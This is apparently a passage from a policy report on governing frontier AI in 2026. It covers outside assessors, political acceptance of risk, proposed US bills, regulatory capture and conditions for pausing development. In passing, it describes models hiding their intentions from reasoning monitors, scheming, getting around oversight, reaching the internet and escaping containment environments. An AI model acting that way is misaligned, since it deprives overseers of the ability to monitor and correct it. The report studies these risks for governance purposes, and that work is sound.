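An outside assessor can check whether the evidence supports a company's conclusion, and has less to gain from a favourable answer. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines a case in which OpenAI mistakenly graded a model's written reasoning during training. This might have taught the model to hide its intentions, which would make its reasoning less useful for monitoring. Redwood talked to OpenAI's staff and mostly agreed with the company's analysis. But a reviewer who starts from a company's own report may be unable to tell what it leaves out.

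METR had far better access at Anthropic, although the company's redactions keep the public from checking much of METR's work. With enough access, assessors can read incident logs, question staff in private and test the safeguards by attacking them. But they can't review activity that nobody logged or ask about experiments they don't know about. Their findings also become outdated quickly when companies replace their models every few months.

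Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out that secrecy about tests and safeguards also creates a legal problem, because it makes it hard to establish who is liable when a system does harm. One partial remedy is to share more information with some people than with others. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) considers what developers should publish and what they should give only to trusted bodies, such as their home governments. It sensibly focuses on the time before training, since an AI that does research inside a company can cause harm long before any release.

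Existing rules only partly cover that period. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's AI Act, covers the company's publicly released models. It covers internal deployment only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. This exception matters because those are the risks that AI control is meant to address.

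### Who should accept the risk?

A safety case can help someone estimate the residual risk, but it can't determine how much risk is acceptable. *The Threshold Problem* (Freese, 2026) argues that this is a political judgement, since a 1% chance of catastrophe may seem small to an executive with billions invested in continuing, but not to the people who would live with the consequences.

Company leaders know the most about the system and can act fastest, but they have the strongest motive to approve it. Outside evaluators are more independent, but no voter or parliament gave them the authority to accept risks for everyone else. Governments have that authority but often lack the staff to use it well.

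The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) shows how easily a government check can become a formality. It comments on a framework that would require CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline the company could go ahead anyway, so an understaffed agency would hardly slow anyone down. The institute notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so the government could run the assessments itself. It thinks this might be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors.

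Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to have more power than that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. It would also let the government block risky training. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

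By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
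- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to Amodei's plan. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to others.

For automated research, it matters a great deal whether a rule applies before a company releases a model or before it starts using the model internally. Requiring approval before release would do little about a model that a company never releases but uses to build its successor. Amodei's waiting period and the SAFE AI Act's limit on the growth of capabilities are both aimed directly at that use.

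A wait of 60 to 90 days would barely have been long enough for the problems of 2026 to surface, let alone for anyone to fix them. Anthropic took about 60 days to detect and report the false tip, and about 90 days passed before Australia heard about the Medicare breach. As a stopgap, Westover would go further and either bar companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research or cap the computing power they spend on that research.

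Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic's models, those 18 months would bring as much progress as three years at the old rate. A regulator could easily start work after the period for which control is best suited.

### "Regulatory capture"

According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry gets control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. A large company might welcome expensive safety requirements if they would ruin its smaller rivals. Suspicion is reasonable, since AI companies have been asking for regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, for example, Lehane (2026) announced that OpenAI wanted Congress to pass mandatory safety rules based on what models can do.

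Westover uses the same phrase but wants a much stricter policy. Westover fears that assessors will approve whatever companies already planned to do, or be more lenient with some companies than others, because nobody can specify exactly what a good safety case looks like.

Both problems are possible, but neither is a good reason to leave the decision to the companies, which would give them even more control over it. Simple rules are harder to capture than complicated ones. A regulator can check whether a company waited 90 days much more easily than whether its argument was sound. But a fixed wait treats a well-protected model and a badly protected one alike. Rules that apply only to highly capable models would spare most small companies.

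Westover concedes that stopping for too long could let an adversary build powerful AI first, but believes the US has a lead of several months over China and should use it.

### When to stop

A company should decide what would make it stop before it has a deadline to meet. Some conditions follow directly from the way control works:

1. An agent contacts something it should have no way to reach. OpenAI now stops a training job automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞.
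2. A safeguard that the safety case relies on stops working, or one of its assumptions turns out to be false.
3. The company finds good evidence that a model is scheming. It should then stop every copy of that model.
4. A model may have become more capable than the attackers who tested the safeguards.
5. Models keep getting out of environments that engineers designed to hold them. The company should then also stop training stronger ones.

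The word "may" in the fourth condition puts the burden of proof on the company. OpenAI applied this standard in August, when it tested its upcoming model Astra and could not "rule out" the most dangerous level of hacking ability. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI did not wait for proof that Astra had reached that level before slowing its development and pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as its safety framework required.

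Conditions tied to the speed of progress are harder to apply, because an acceleration is much harder to detect than a gap in a log. *Anthropic RSI-Warnung* (Januschewsky, 2026) points out that Anthropic admitted in the revised prospectus for its stock market listing that it had so far noticed accelerations in AI progress only in hindsight. A company that plans to stop when progress gets too fast might therefore find out several months late that it has.

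Restarting needs a condition as well. Somebody should have to explain what failed, show that the repair works and make the safety case again. Two weeks without an incident isn't enough, for the same reasons that a clean record is weak evidence.

Stopping costs money, and a company that stops alone may lose ground to its rivals. Companies can also change policies that become inconvenient. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* that Anthropic weakened its safety policy in February under competitive pressure. In November, staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic accused management of putting the race ahead of safety, according to an Axios report summarised in The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*.

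OpenAI's pauses in August and September show that companies can stop despite this pressure. But OpenAI paused after embarrassing failures, when the public was watching and continuing would have hurt the company too. A company would find it much harder to stop a profitable project if nothing had gone wrong yet and an internal reviewer had only found a flaw in an argument.

A rule that bound every company would make stopping easier for each of them, and such a rule has unusually wide support. More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* lists the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the signatories. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, other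 major developers backed the call, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

At the end of November, OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show that their safeguards are adequate before going beyond each limit. OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be or what a company would have to do to pass the check, and companies have not yet agreed on these details.
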